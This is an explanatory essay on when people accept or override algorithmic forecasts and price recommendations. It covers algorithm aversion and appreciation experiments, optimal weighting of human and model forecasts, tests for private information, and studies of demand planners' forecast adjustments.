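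Disappointment is only part of the explanation. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63 per cent of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Participants also believed that people learn from their mistakes and improve with practice more than models do, which could make human errors easier to forgive.

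Participants in these experiments were students and online workers who faced an all-or-nothing choice and had no information that the model lacked. A demand planner, by contrast, can keep the software and change one forecast. The effect also isn't automatic, since aversion to the algorithm did not clearly increase right after bad advice in a later online experiment with repeated forecasts.

### Preferring an algorithm to another person

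Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them all that 163 pounds was the advised answer, which was one pound too low, and let them guess again. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, while those who believed it was other people's average guess gave it 0.30. The label made a similar difference when participants predicted song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers called this algorithm appreciation, and academics who study judgment had predicted the reverse.

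The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The people guessing weights had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, and their alternative was advice from strangers. When Logg and colleagues used the airline task, again without showing past results, 88 per cent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of software may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

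People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underuse it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24, where 1 means adopting the advice completely. The researchers' benchmark weights were 1 and 0.5, so participants underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

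Professional forecasters showed no such preference. The researchers compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, on one weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals relied little on advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs' when algorithmic advice was available. The accuracy result is less certain than the finding that they discounted advice, because it rests on only three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. The professionals discounted human advice as well, so "algorithm aversion" is probably the wrong name for what they did.

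### A small amount of control

If people dislike committing to an imperfect model, they might accept it more readily if they could correct it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in the maths-test experiments. They told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then asked them to choose between its forecasts and their own. In the first study, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

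The size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 per cent of those who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it. Among those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 per cent. Participants adjusted forecasts by less than their limit on average, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33.

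In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been and then chose a method for ten more. More than four in five used the model in some way. Among those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round, 30 per cent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. However, the people who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own in that round, so they had not seen errors of their own that might have lowered their confidence in their judgement.

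| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model without changes | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the top two rows is small and could be due to chance. Limited adjustments did not measurably improve the forecasts, but they helped by keeping people from abandoning the model. Participants chose their own method, so the table compares different kinds of people as well as different methods.

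A tight limit on adjustments worked in these experiments because no participant had private information. If the hotel manager could change prices by no more than €5, she would happily use the software but couldn't cut a price from €140 to €110 if the fair were cancelled. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. They also found that people want control over forecasts made by other people as well as by algorithms. When participants could adjust another participant's forecasts by up to five percentiles, the share who chose to use them rose from 21 to 41 per cent, an increase similar to that for the algorithm (46 to 69 per cent).

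### Other reasons for an override

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, argue that several mechanisms produce the aversion, and they list first a desire for agency, the wish to make one's own decisions. The modification experiments support the role of agency. Allowing participants to move a forecast by two percentiles gave them almost no influence over the result, but many more of them were willing to use the model.

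In a company, this wish mixes with concern about one's job. A planner who accepts every forecast for a year may wonder how her employer will see her role, and a few visible changes show that she has been at work. This is plausible, but the experiments can't test it because their participants had no boss or job to protect. The same worry could also lead reviewers to accept recommendations, since "I followed the system" may be a safer excuse than "I overrode it" if a price turns out to be wrong.

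Reviewers can also mistake noise for a signal. Suppose weekly sales of a coat vary randomly around a steady 100. Three weeks of sales will still come out in rising order, such as 94, 101 and 109, one time in six. A planner with 3,000 such products would therefore see about 500 false upward trends every week. If she raises the forecast for each of them, she adds error to forecasts that were fine. This could explain the small, frequent forecast changes in company records, but a wish to look busy would explain them equally well.

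The experiments offer some indirect evidence. Participants who could adjust the maths-test forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 5 on average, although they had no information the model lacked. In the business-school task, people and the model also worked from the same data, but people's forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.16, compared with 0.53 for the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants knew part of the reason for this gap, since they rated the model better than people at weighing information consistently.

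Reviewers can keep following an old rule after new software arrives. A hotel manager who has always filled the house by Thursday will see empty rooms on Friday as a pricing mistake, even if the last few guests to book would have paid more. This happened at Zara, where managers had run clearance sales by their own routines before software recommended the prices. In such cases, the reviewer may accept the algorithm's demand forecast but have a different goal for pricing. Neither a more accurate forecast nor a better record of past forecasts will settle that disagreement.

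Companies try to fix distrust of unexplained outputs more often than any other motive for rejecting or changing recommendations, usually by adding an explanation. This distrust is worth taking seriously, partly because managers at the Chinese hotel chain refused to act on room allocations they couldn't explain. But participants in the weight-guessing experiment relied on the algorithm more than on other people, even though all they learned about how it worked was that it had used earlier guesses.

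### Explanations and the rental price

*Explaining Away AI Insights*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, describes a pricing experiment by Jenkin, Ovchinnikov and colleagues. The researchers asked 363 business students to play hosts on a rental site like Airbnb and told them that similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170 a night. Each student set an initial price, received a recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser, and could ask for an explanation before setting the final price. Some recommendations were higher than the student's price and some were lower, but all would have increased expected revenue.

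Students were significantly less likely to accept a recommendation to lower the price than one to raise it. They were somewhat more likely to follow the AI than the human, even when it advised a cut, which is consistent with algorithm appreciation. Only half asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than they asked the human. Many of those who asked still kept their first price.

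The researchers attribute the resistance to price cuts to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose a host charges $160 and rents the home on half of all nights, for an average of $80 a night. At $130 she would rent it on three nights in four and average $97.50. The $30 she gives up on each booking is easy to see, whereas the extra bookings are only a probability. Students may also have thought a cut was unnecessary because they had just heard that homes rented at up to $170.

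Ownership may give real hosts another reason to reject recommended prices. Smith School of Business reports that practitioners blame hosts' resistance to Airbnb's pricing tool on people's tendency to value their own property more than other people's, which makes the recommended price seem too low. The experiment can't confirm this because the students had no property of their own to price.

The study also can't show that explanations are useless, because students chose whether to ask for one, and those who asked may have been the most doubtful to begin with. A fair test would show explanations to a random half of the participants. The finding that many people don't read optional explanations does apply to business software.

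### When people rely too much and when too little

One reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same month. Suppose the hotel's software recommends 100 prices, of which 90 are good and ten are bad. The manager remembers an absurd price from a concert weekend, so she overrides five good recommendations for concert weekends and accepts the rest unread. Her adherence is 95 per cent, but she has accepted all ten bad prices and rejected five good ones.

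Five conditions help to predict which mistake is more likely. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | More acceptance when | More rejection when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | Mistakes go unnoticed | The reviewer has seen mistakes | Tested |
| Default | The recommendation takes effect by itself | The old price stays until someone acts | Conjecture, with support from hotel records |
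| Workload | A busy reviewer can accept by doing nothing | A busy reviewer has to act to accept | Tested for missed errors, conjecture for rejected advice |
| Expertise | The reviewer has little experience | The reviewer has long experience | Tested, but in separate experiments |
| Independent estimate | The reviewer sees the recommendation first | The reviewer forms a view first | Partly tested |

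Dietvorst's group tested the effect of visible errors by randomly assigning who saw the model's results. A hotel manager, however, notices some pricing errors more easily than others. Empty rooms catch her attention, but a full hotel hides a price that was too low, so she may come to distrust high recommendations and never question low ones. No experiment described here tests this, and the students in the rental experiment, who received no feedback, resisted low prices instead.

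The best evidence on defaults comes from the nine European hotels, where most recommendations went unused because managers took no action. It would be a mistake to call this aversion, since the managers had often not looked at the recommendation. The study did not test similar hotels where recommendations took effect unless a manager rejected them, so we can only guess how much that would increase adherence.

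A heavy workload probably makes people more likely to stick with the default, whatever it is. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with several tasks missed failures that people with one task caught. The aversion experiments gave participants a single task and plenty of time, conditions that make it easier to second-guess a model. If the software's forecasts take effect without her approval, an overworked planner may reject few of them, good or bad.

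Experience seems to make people rely more on their own judgment, whether or not it is better than the advice. This protected the most experienced radiologists somewhat when the supposed AI was wrong, but it made the national security professionals less accurate when the advice was good. The pattern is consistent, but it combines results from medicine and political forecasting. An experiment that gave the same professionals both good and bad recommendations about their own products would provide much stronger evidence.

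Part of the apparent conflict may come from how the experiments are designed. Studies of automation bias usually show people the system's output while they work, whereas studies of algorithm aversion usually ask for a person's own estimate or offer it as the alternative. Seeing advice first seems to increase reliance on it whether the advice is wrong, as in several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review, or mostly good, as in the maths test. A manager who writes down her own price before she opens the dashboard will therefore probably give less weight to every recommendation. This saves her money on the weekend of the cancelled fair but loses her some on an ordinary Saturday, when the software forecasts better than she does.

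## When a human override can improve on the algorithm

A demand planner who forecasts less accurately than her software can still improve its forecasts if the two make different mistakes. When the software forecasts too many sales and she forecasts too few, a number in between is often closer to actual sales than either forecast. Her forecast adds little when both miss in the same direction, even if she is very experienced.

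### How much weight a less accurate person deserves

The earlier formula for the best weight assumed that the planner's errors and the software's were independent. To allow for errors that overlap, suppose a company gives the planner's forecast a weight of w and the software's forecast the remaining 1 − w, and neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Let σm be the typical size of the machine's errors (strictly, their standard deviation) and σh the typical size of the human's. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The average squared error of the combined forecast is then

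(1 − w)²σm² + w²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσmσh.

The last term grows with ρ because averaging can't remove a mistake that both forecasts share. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the human estimate:

w = (σm² − ρσmσh) / (σm² + σh² − 2ρσmσh).

If the software typically misses by 10 coats and the planner by 15, the best weight depends on how far their errors overlap.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the planner | Typical error at that weight | Typical error of a plain average |
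|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

If the planner's errors are unrelated to the software's, her forecast should get almost a third of the weight, even though her typical error is 50 per cent larger. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, her forecast can barely improve on the software's, and a simple average of the two is worse than the software alone. Above a correlation of 0.67, the ratio of the software's typical error to hers (σm/σh), her forecast should get no positive weight.

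A company rarely knows the correlation precisely. If two years of monthly forecasts show a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.75. The planner might therefore deserve more than a quarter of the weight, or none.

People who combine the numbers in their heads may ignore the correlation. If the planner assumes that the errors are unrelated when the correlation is really 0.5, she gives her own forecast a weight of 0.31, and the typical error is 10.1 coats, no better than using the algorithm's forecast alone. Radiologists seem to make the same mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and didn't account for the overlap with their own information. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) trace the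 weak response to AI more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a lack of confidence in the AI.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory of the same concern. In its model, the benefit of AI assistance depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows, and on whether the person accounts for the overlap between the two. An accurate recommendation can therefore be of little use to a manager who has already drawn the same conclusion from the same bookings.

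### Half model, half manager

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business settings. In every setting, a combination of model and manager beat either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16 per cent, over the better of the two. These figures imply that the better single forecast explained a little over half the variation and the combination about 65 per cent, which would cut the typical error by roughly a tenth.

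They also assessed a rule of thumb that gives the model and the manager equal weight. Equal weights are best when both are equally accurate, whatever the correlation between their errors, and a company can use the rule without estimating anything. But in the coat example, a plain average beats the software only if the correlation is below 0.25. The models of 1990 were simple, and a company whose software now draws on far more data should probably give its managers less than half the weight.

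The result fits a broader finding about forecasts. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that the leading entries in the M4 Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, combined several methods. They add that combining methods helps more when they are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated.

A company can influence that correlation through the information it gives its forecasters. *Effective judgmental forecasting in the context of fashion products* describes a field experiment on forecasts for new music releases. Forecasters did best with both historical data and information about the current context when the company relied on their judgement alone, but restricting what they saw worked better when their judgement was to be combined with a statistical forecast. This makes sense if the statistical forecast already covers the history,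 since a forecaster who studies the same figures will tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Testing for private information

Human and machine errors are least likely to overlap when the person has private information, such as the email about the cancelled trade fair. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such information. An outcome depends on the data available to the algorithm, private information and chance, and an expert may use both the data and the private information in her forecast. If she adds no information to the data, her forecasts will be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same data.

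Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's can't show whether she has information it lacks. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is X + U plus noise. The algorithm uses X precisely, while the expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative and adds some noise of her own. She can easily be less accurate than the algorithm, but her forecast still contains information about U that the algorithm cannot learn.

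The test swaps forecasts between matched cases. Suppose the hotel software had identical inputs for two Saturdays. The manager forecast 25 bookings for one and 31 for the other, and 24 and 30 guests booked, respectively. Her squared errors add up to 2, but they would add up to 74 if the two forecasts were swapped. A manager with no extra information would be as likely to get the forecasts the wrong way round as the right way round.

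An expert could get one pair right by luck, so the test uses many pairs of cases with the same or nearly the same inputs. It swaps the expert's forecasts within each pair with a probability of one half, recalculates the total error, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the shuffled forecasts hardly ever do better than the real ones, the expert was very probably using information that the algorithm lacked.

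Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

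Judged by accuracy alone, the doctors did poorly. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, although only about 42 per cent had one of these outcomes. Their decisions were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed care, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors.

The swap test was more favourable to the doctors. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. They had admitted the right one in 42 of those 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. Doctors can ask about things the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding.

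A company could adapt this test to its planners' forecasts. Retail software may use hundreds of inputs, so two products will rarely match on all of them. Alur and colleagues point out that one can match cases on the algorithm's forecast instead, for example by pairing products for which it predicted 100 sales. A positive result is then harder to interpret, because the planner may know something the software doesn't, or she may be making better use of data that the software has but handles badly. In the second case, a better model would fix the problem without human review.

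The test is also unreliable when the expert's decision affects the outcome. This was less of a problem in the emergency departments, because a specialist rather than the admitting doctor usually decided on urgent treatment. In pricing, the problem is serious because a manager who cuts the price brings in more bookings, which helps her own prediction come true. The hotel should test her forecast of bookings at a fixed price rather than the prices she sets.

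A clear positive result shows that the manager has information the software lacks, but her overrides may not help. Forecast value added measures whether they improved the final forecast. She could know about a cancelled fair and still cut the price far too much. She may also lose her information advantage over time. If most of her useful overrides concern trade fairs, the hotel could feed the organisers' announcements into the software.

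### Asking for the adjustment

A manager who knows about the cancellation can give a complete forecast or a correction to the software's forecast. Suppose the software expects 28 bookings at €140, which would be right if the fair were going ahead, but the true figure without the fair is 16. The manager would have expected 34 bookings with the fair, which is six too many. She thinks the cancellation will reduce bookings by ten, when it will reduce them by 12. Her complete forecast is therefore 24, which is eight too high. If the hotel asks her only how much to adjust the software's forecast for the cancellation, she says to subtract ten, and the corrected forecast is 18, which is two too high.

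Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call her answer a private information adjustment. They prove, in a simplified model, that when people make random errors, giving the algorithm this adjustment produces more accurate predictions than giving it a direct forecast. This is because her complete forecast includes her mistakes about ordinary Saturdays, which the software already predicts better than she does, while the adjustment leaves those mistakes out. If she made no random errors, the hotel could work out the adjustment from her complete forecast, and the wording of the question would matter much less. Ibrahim's group also applied the approach outside retail, to predict how long surgery will take.

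Left to themselves, people seem to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

Suppose the hotel manager always averages her forecast with the software's. On a weekend when the fair takes place, the software correctly forecasts 28 bookings, she expects 22, and the average of 25 is three too low. On the weekend of the cancellation, the software still forecasts 28, she correctly expects 16, and the average of 22 is six too high. She gives the software too little weight on the first weekend and too much on the second, so no fixed weight would be right for both. Telling her to "trust the system more" would improve the first forecast but worsen the second.

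In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and her colleagues showed participants an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25 per cent, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third, steering participants away from averaging and towards changing the prediction only on the basis of private information cut the error by 34 per cent.

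These are large effects for simple changes. They suggest that a line on the screen listing the software's inputs might have been enough to help the manager who accepted €140 because she assumed the software had accounted for the cancellation. However, the experiments gave people private information in a controlled task, while a real manager has to judge whether a rumour about next month's fair is worth acting on.

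### Ten repairs and 49 needless changes

When a reviewer can only accept or override a recommendation, the balance between good and bad overrides matters more than the weight given to her judgment. Suppose the software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are badly wrong. The reviewer corrects half of these and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the other 980, making 10 repairs and 49 needless changes. Even before counting the cost of her time, review is worthwhile only if the average repair is worth more than 4.9 times the cost of the average needless change.

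The 4.9 is surprisingly high for someone who leaves 95 per cent of good recommendations alone. It comes from the rarity of bad ones. If p is the share of recommendations that are badly wrong, s the share of those she catches and f the share of good ones she changes, then the value of a repair divided by the cost of a needless change must exceed

(1 − p)f / (ps).

Catching all 20 errors would halve the figure to 2.45. Cutting needless changes from 5 to 1 per cent would lower it to 0.98, so making fewer needless changes can help more than catching more errors. If the software improves until only five recommendations in 1,000 are badly wrong, the same reviewer's average repair must be worth about 20 times what the average needless change costs. A useful review may therefore become harmful if a company upgrades its software without changing how it reviews the recommendations.

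The cost of a needless change depends on its size. In the invented hotel, correcting €140 to €110 after the cancellation saves €180, so ten such corrections save €1,800. If each of the 49 needless changes moves a good price by €5 and loses €5, together they lose €245. That leaves €1,555, enough to pay for just under four minutes of the manager's time per recommendation at €4 for ten minutes. If she instead cuts a good price of €140 to €120 each time, as a manager might after seeing one absurd recommendation, the hotel runs out of rooms and takes €3,600 instead of €3,920. At €320 per change, the 49 changes lose €15,680.

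The rate of needless changes may also be higher than 5 per cent. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, members of the public judging used-car prices rejected about 28 per cent of correct advice and 39 per cent of wrong advice. At those rates, a reviewer of these 1,000 recommendations would make about 35 needless changes for every repair. Professionals with private information should do better, but a company can only find out whether they do by recording both needless changes and repairs.

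### Turning human knowledge into a limit

A company can also use what people know without asking them to judge every case. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies an analyst who puts a ceiling on the algorithm's output. In its example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and decides that anything above $5.00 is unreasonable, so the price becomes $5.00. Recommendations below the ceiling go through unchanged.

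The paper's main result is that if the algorithm's decisions get ever closer to the best ones as data accumulates, and the human limit doesn't improve, the limit usually brings no benefit once there is enough data. By then, it mostly blocks prices that are unusual but right.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the manager of the invented hotel caps November prices at €130. When the fair takes place, the cap costs €20, because €140 would have been the best price. When the fair is cancelled and the software has no data on the cancellation, the cap lowers the price from €140 to €130 and saves €100. The cap therefore pays if the fair is cancelled on more than one in six of the weekends when the software recommends €140. Once the software receives cancellation data, the cap only loses money.

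Chen and colleagues identify three situations in which a limit can help no matter how much data the algorithm has. In the first, the algorithm doesn't fully account for competitors, perhaps because it can't observe their prices. Matching a competitor's price whenever the algorithm would charge more can then raise profit, provided the competitor's price is close to the equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its price alone.

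An algorithm may also assume the wrong shape for demand. If it fits a straight line to demand that follows a curve, more data will only narrow its estimate around a wrong price. A manager who checks which past price earned the most makes no assumption about the shape of demand, so her rule of thumb can correct the software's worst mistakes.

Finally, data errors may distort the algorithm's output while hardly affecting a rule based on long experience. Chen and colleagues cite a real example from a study of child-maltreatment hotlines by Fogliato and colleagues. A technical fault had fed incorrect inputs to a risk-scoring tool, and staff were more likely to override the scores that were wrong.

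The theory uses linear regression as its algorithm. It takes the human rule as given, so it doesn't show that managers choose good limits. It suggests that a company should look for useful limits in markets where the software has only partial data, and in data that someone still types in by hand.

### What happened when researchers combined people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper expresses the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

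People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). A software company can therefore truthfully report a large gain by comparing assisted managers with unassisted ones, even if its client would have done better still by letting the software decide.

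The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A lack of human knowledge can't alone explain these losses, because a combined forecast can always match the better of its two inputs by giving the other no weight. People must have given their own judgement too much weight, or used it in the wrong cases.

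Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The explanation is plausible but is still a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't vary people's skill on the same task.

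The type of task made a significant difference, but showing an explanation or the AI's confidence did not on average. Combinations of humans and AI lost performance on decisions among fixed options (g = −0.27), which pricing is closer to than to creating open-ended content. The average for creating open-ended content was positive (g = 0.19), though not clearly different from zero.

The average may not apply directly to a pricing department. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. More than 95 per cent of the systems left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of combining the two. Many experiments also measured overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but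 very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The 1,000 recommendations above show how costly those errors would have to be.

One alternative is to let a formula combine the human and machine judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) does this by giving more weight to the judgement made with greater confidence in each case. Adding human judgements to those of one or more machines consistently improved performance in image classification and in forecasting the results of neuroscience studies. The contrast with the losses in the meta-analysis suggests that people's estimates often contain useful information that they fail to use when they make the final choice.

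The problem persists with newer language models. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, a 2026 study accepted by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds most directly to the meta-analysis by re-analysing the same experiments. Few of them gave participants feedback on how their decisions had turned out. In those that did, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone, especially when the AI also explained its output. With so few such experiments, the difference could have other causes, but it is reasonable to expect that people need feedback to learn when to trust their own judgement.

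## What happens when planners change demand forecasts

Demand planners' overrides are easier to judge than most overrides because a company can store the software's forecast, the planner's final forecast and the actual sales. Comparing the three shows whether an override helped. Researchers have done this for tens of thousands of forecasts.

### A month of forecast meetings

The four British-based companies observed for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) followed much the same routine. At the start of each month, or each week at the one retailer, software produced a forecast for every product from its past sales. Most of the methods were versions of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales but gives recent ones more weight. People from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to compare the forecasts with promotion plans,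 weather forecasts, stock levels and news from customers. A summary screen could highlight products whose last forecast had been very inaccurate. The group then agreed on the final forecasts.

These reviews can take a lot of time. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that a pharmaceutical company's 17 meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If each forecaster spent 40 hours a week only on reviews, they would have about 22 seconds per forecast, so it isn't surprising that most went through unchanged.

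A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early on and approve later ones with little scrutiny. If this anecdote is right, a product's place on the agenda partly determines whether its forecast changes. Companies also keep poor records of why they change forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69 per cent claimed that their companies recorded the reason for every override, but none of the four companies in the study did so effectively. Without a recorded reason, nobody can later tell whether an override came from a customer's phone call or a hunch.

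### Calculating forecast value added

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 coats, the planner raises the forecast to 130, and the shops sell 110. Subtracting the error after the override from the software's error gives

forecast value added = |100 − 110| − |130 − 110| = 10 − 20 = −10.

The planner was right to expect sales above 100, but she raised the forecast too far. A change in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the change needed, so a change that is too small still helps. A change in the wrong direction always increases the error. Here the forecast needed to rise by 10, so any rise of less than 20 would have helped. A rise to 115, for example, would have cut the error by 5.

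A company can also score each step separately. Doherty (2024) describes this as a way to evaluate what each human input contributes, including those from sales, marketing and finance, so that the company can eliminate waste. Suppose the shops sold 95 coats last month, and the review meeting had cut the planner's forecast from 130 to 120. The meeting reduced the forecast error from 35 coats to 25.

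| Step | Forecast | Error | Value added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last month's sales | 95 | 15 | |
| Software | 100 | 10 | +5 |
| Planner | 130 | 20 | −10 |
| Review meeting | 120 | 10 | +10 |

The meeting scores well, although all it did was undo part of the planner's mistake. Taken together, the two human steps added nothing.

One month's score proves little, because the planner may have had good reason to expect 130 sales and been unlucky. The score is also wrong if the shops had only 110 coats and customers wanted 130.

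### What 66,000 forecasts showed

The best-known study of planners' changes to forecasts is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009). They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that overrides improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger changes tended to help more, smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. Some figures in the 2006 working paper, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, may differ from the published ones.

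The working paper covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products. A pharmaceutical company changed 63 per cent of its monthly forecasts, a food company 92 per cent and a maker of household products 61 per cent. A retailer changed 14 per cent of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8 per cent in another. The overall rate was only 19 per cent because the retailer supplied most of the forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin give an average of 75 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Even the three manufacturers had a combined rate of about 70 per cent.

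The changes were often large. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20 per cent of the software's forecast and the median decrease was 14 per cent. The table below shows the forecast error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after planners changed the forecast.

| Type of change | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 |
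| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 |

When planners lowered forecasts, the mean and median errors fell at both the retailer and the manufacturers. When they raised forecasts, both errors roughly doubled at the retailer. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts increased the mean error but reduced the median error, partly because of how percentage errors work.

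The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to change. The software's median error was about 14 per cent on the forecasts they left alone and about 20 per cent on those they changed. When planners lowered forecasts, the typical forecast went from 14 per cent too high to only 2 per cent too low. When they raised forecasts, it went from 10 per cent too low to 9 per cent too high, so the error was about as large as before.

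Size mattered partly because large changes were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size. At the manufacturers, 74 per cent of large upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of small ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Small changes may be hedges, or a way for planners to show that they have looked at the forecast.

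Fildes and Goodwin calculate that overrides at the three manufacturers reduced the mean percentage error by 3.6 points, and would have reduced it by over 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. The second figure seems too high, because in the working paper 20 points is the average improvement among only the forecasts that planners lowered, while 3.6 points is the average over all 7,405 changed forecasts. Averaged over all the changed forecasts, the improvement from downward changes alone would be about 9 points, which is still two and a half times what the companies achieved.

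Some of the planners' useful overrides may have corrected software that was slow to react or badly set up. Such corrections need no private information, and better software could make them. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have beaten both the software's forecasts and the final ones. Fildes and Goodwin criticise planners for studying the latest movements in sales and neglecting older data, and some companies fitted their statistical methods to only six months of history. Yet in the working paper, the overrides that improved accuracy most were those that followed the latest movement in sales.

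### Why raising a forecast so often backfires

Fildes and Goodwin's main explanation is that planners are too optimistic about the effects of promotions and price cuts, and that enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them. The manufacturers' upward changes fit this account. The final forecast was too high in 66 per cent of cases, and the change was in the wrong direction in 34 per cent.

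Optimism explains downward changes less well. An optimistic planner should lower a forecast too little, leaving it above actual sales. This happened at the manufacturers in 46 per cent of cases, about what one would expect from unbiased planners. Perhaps planners lower a forecast only when bad news, such as a lost customer, is hard to ignore, but raise one because they hope for higher sales.

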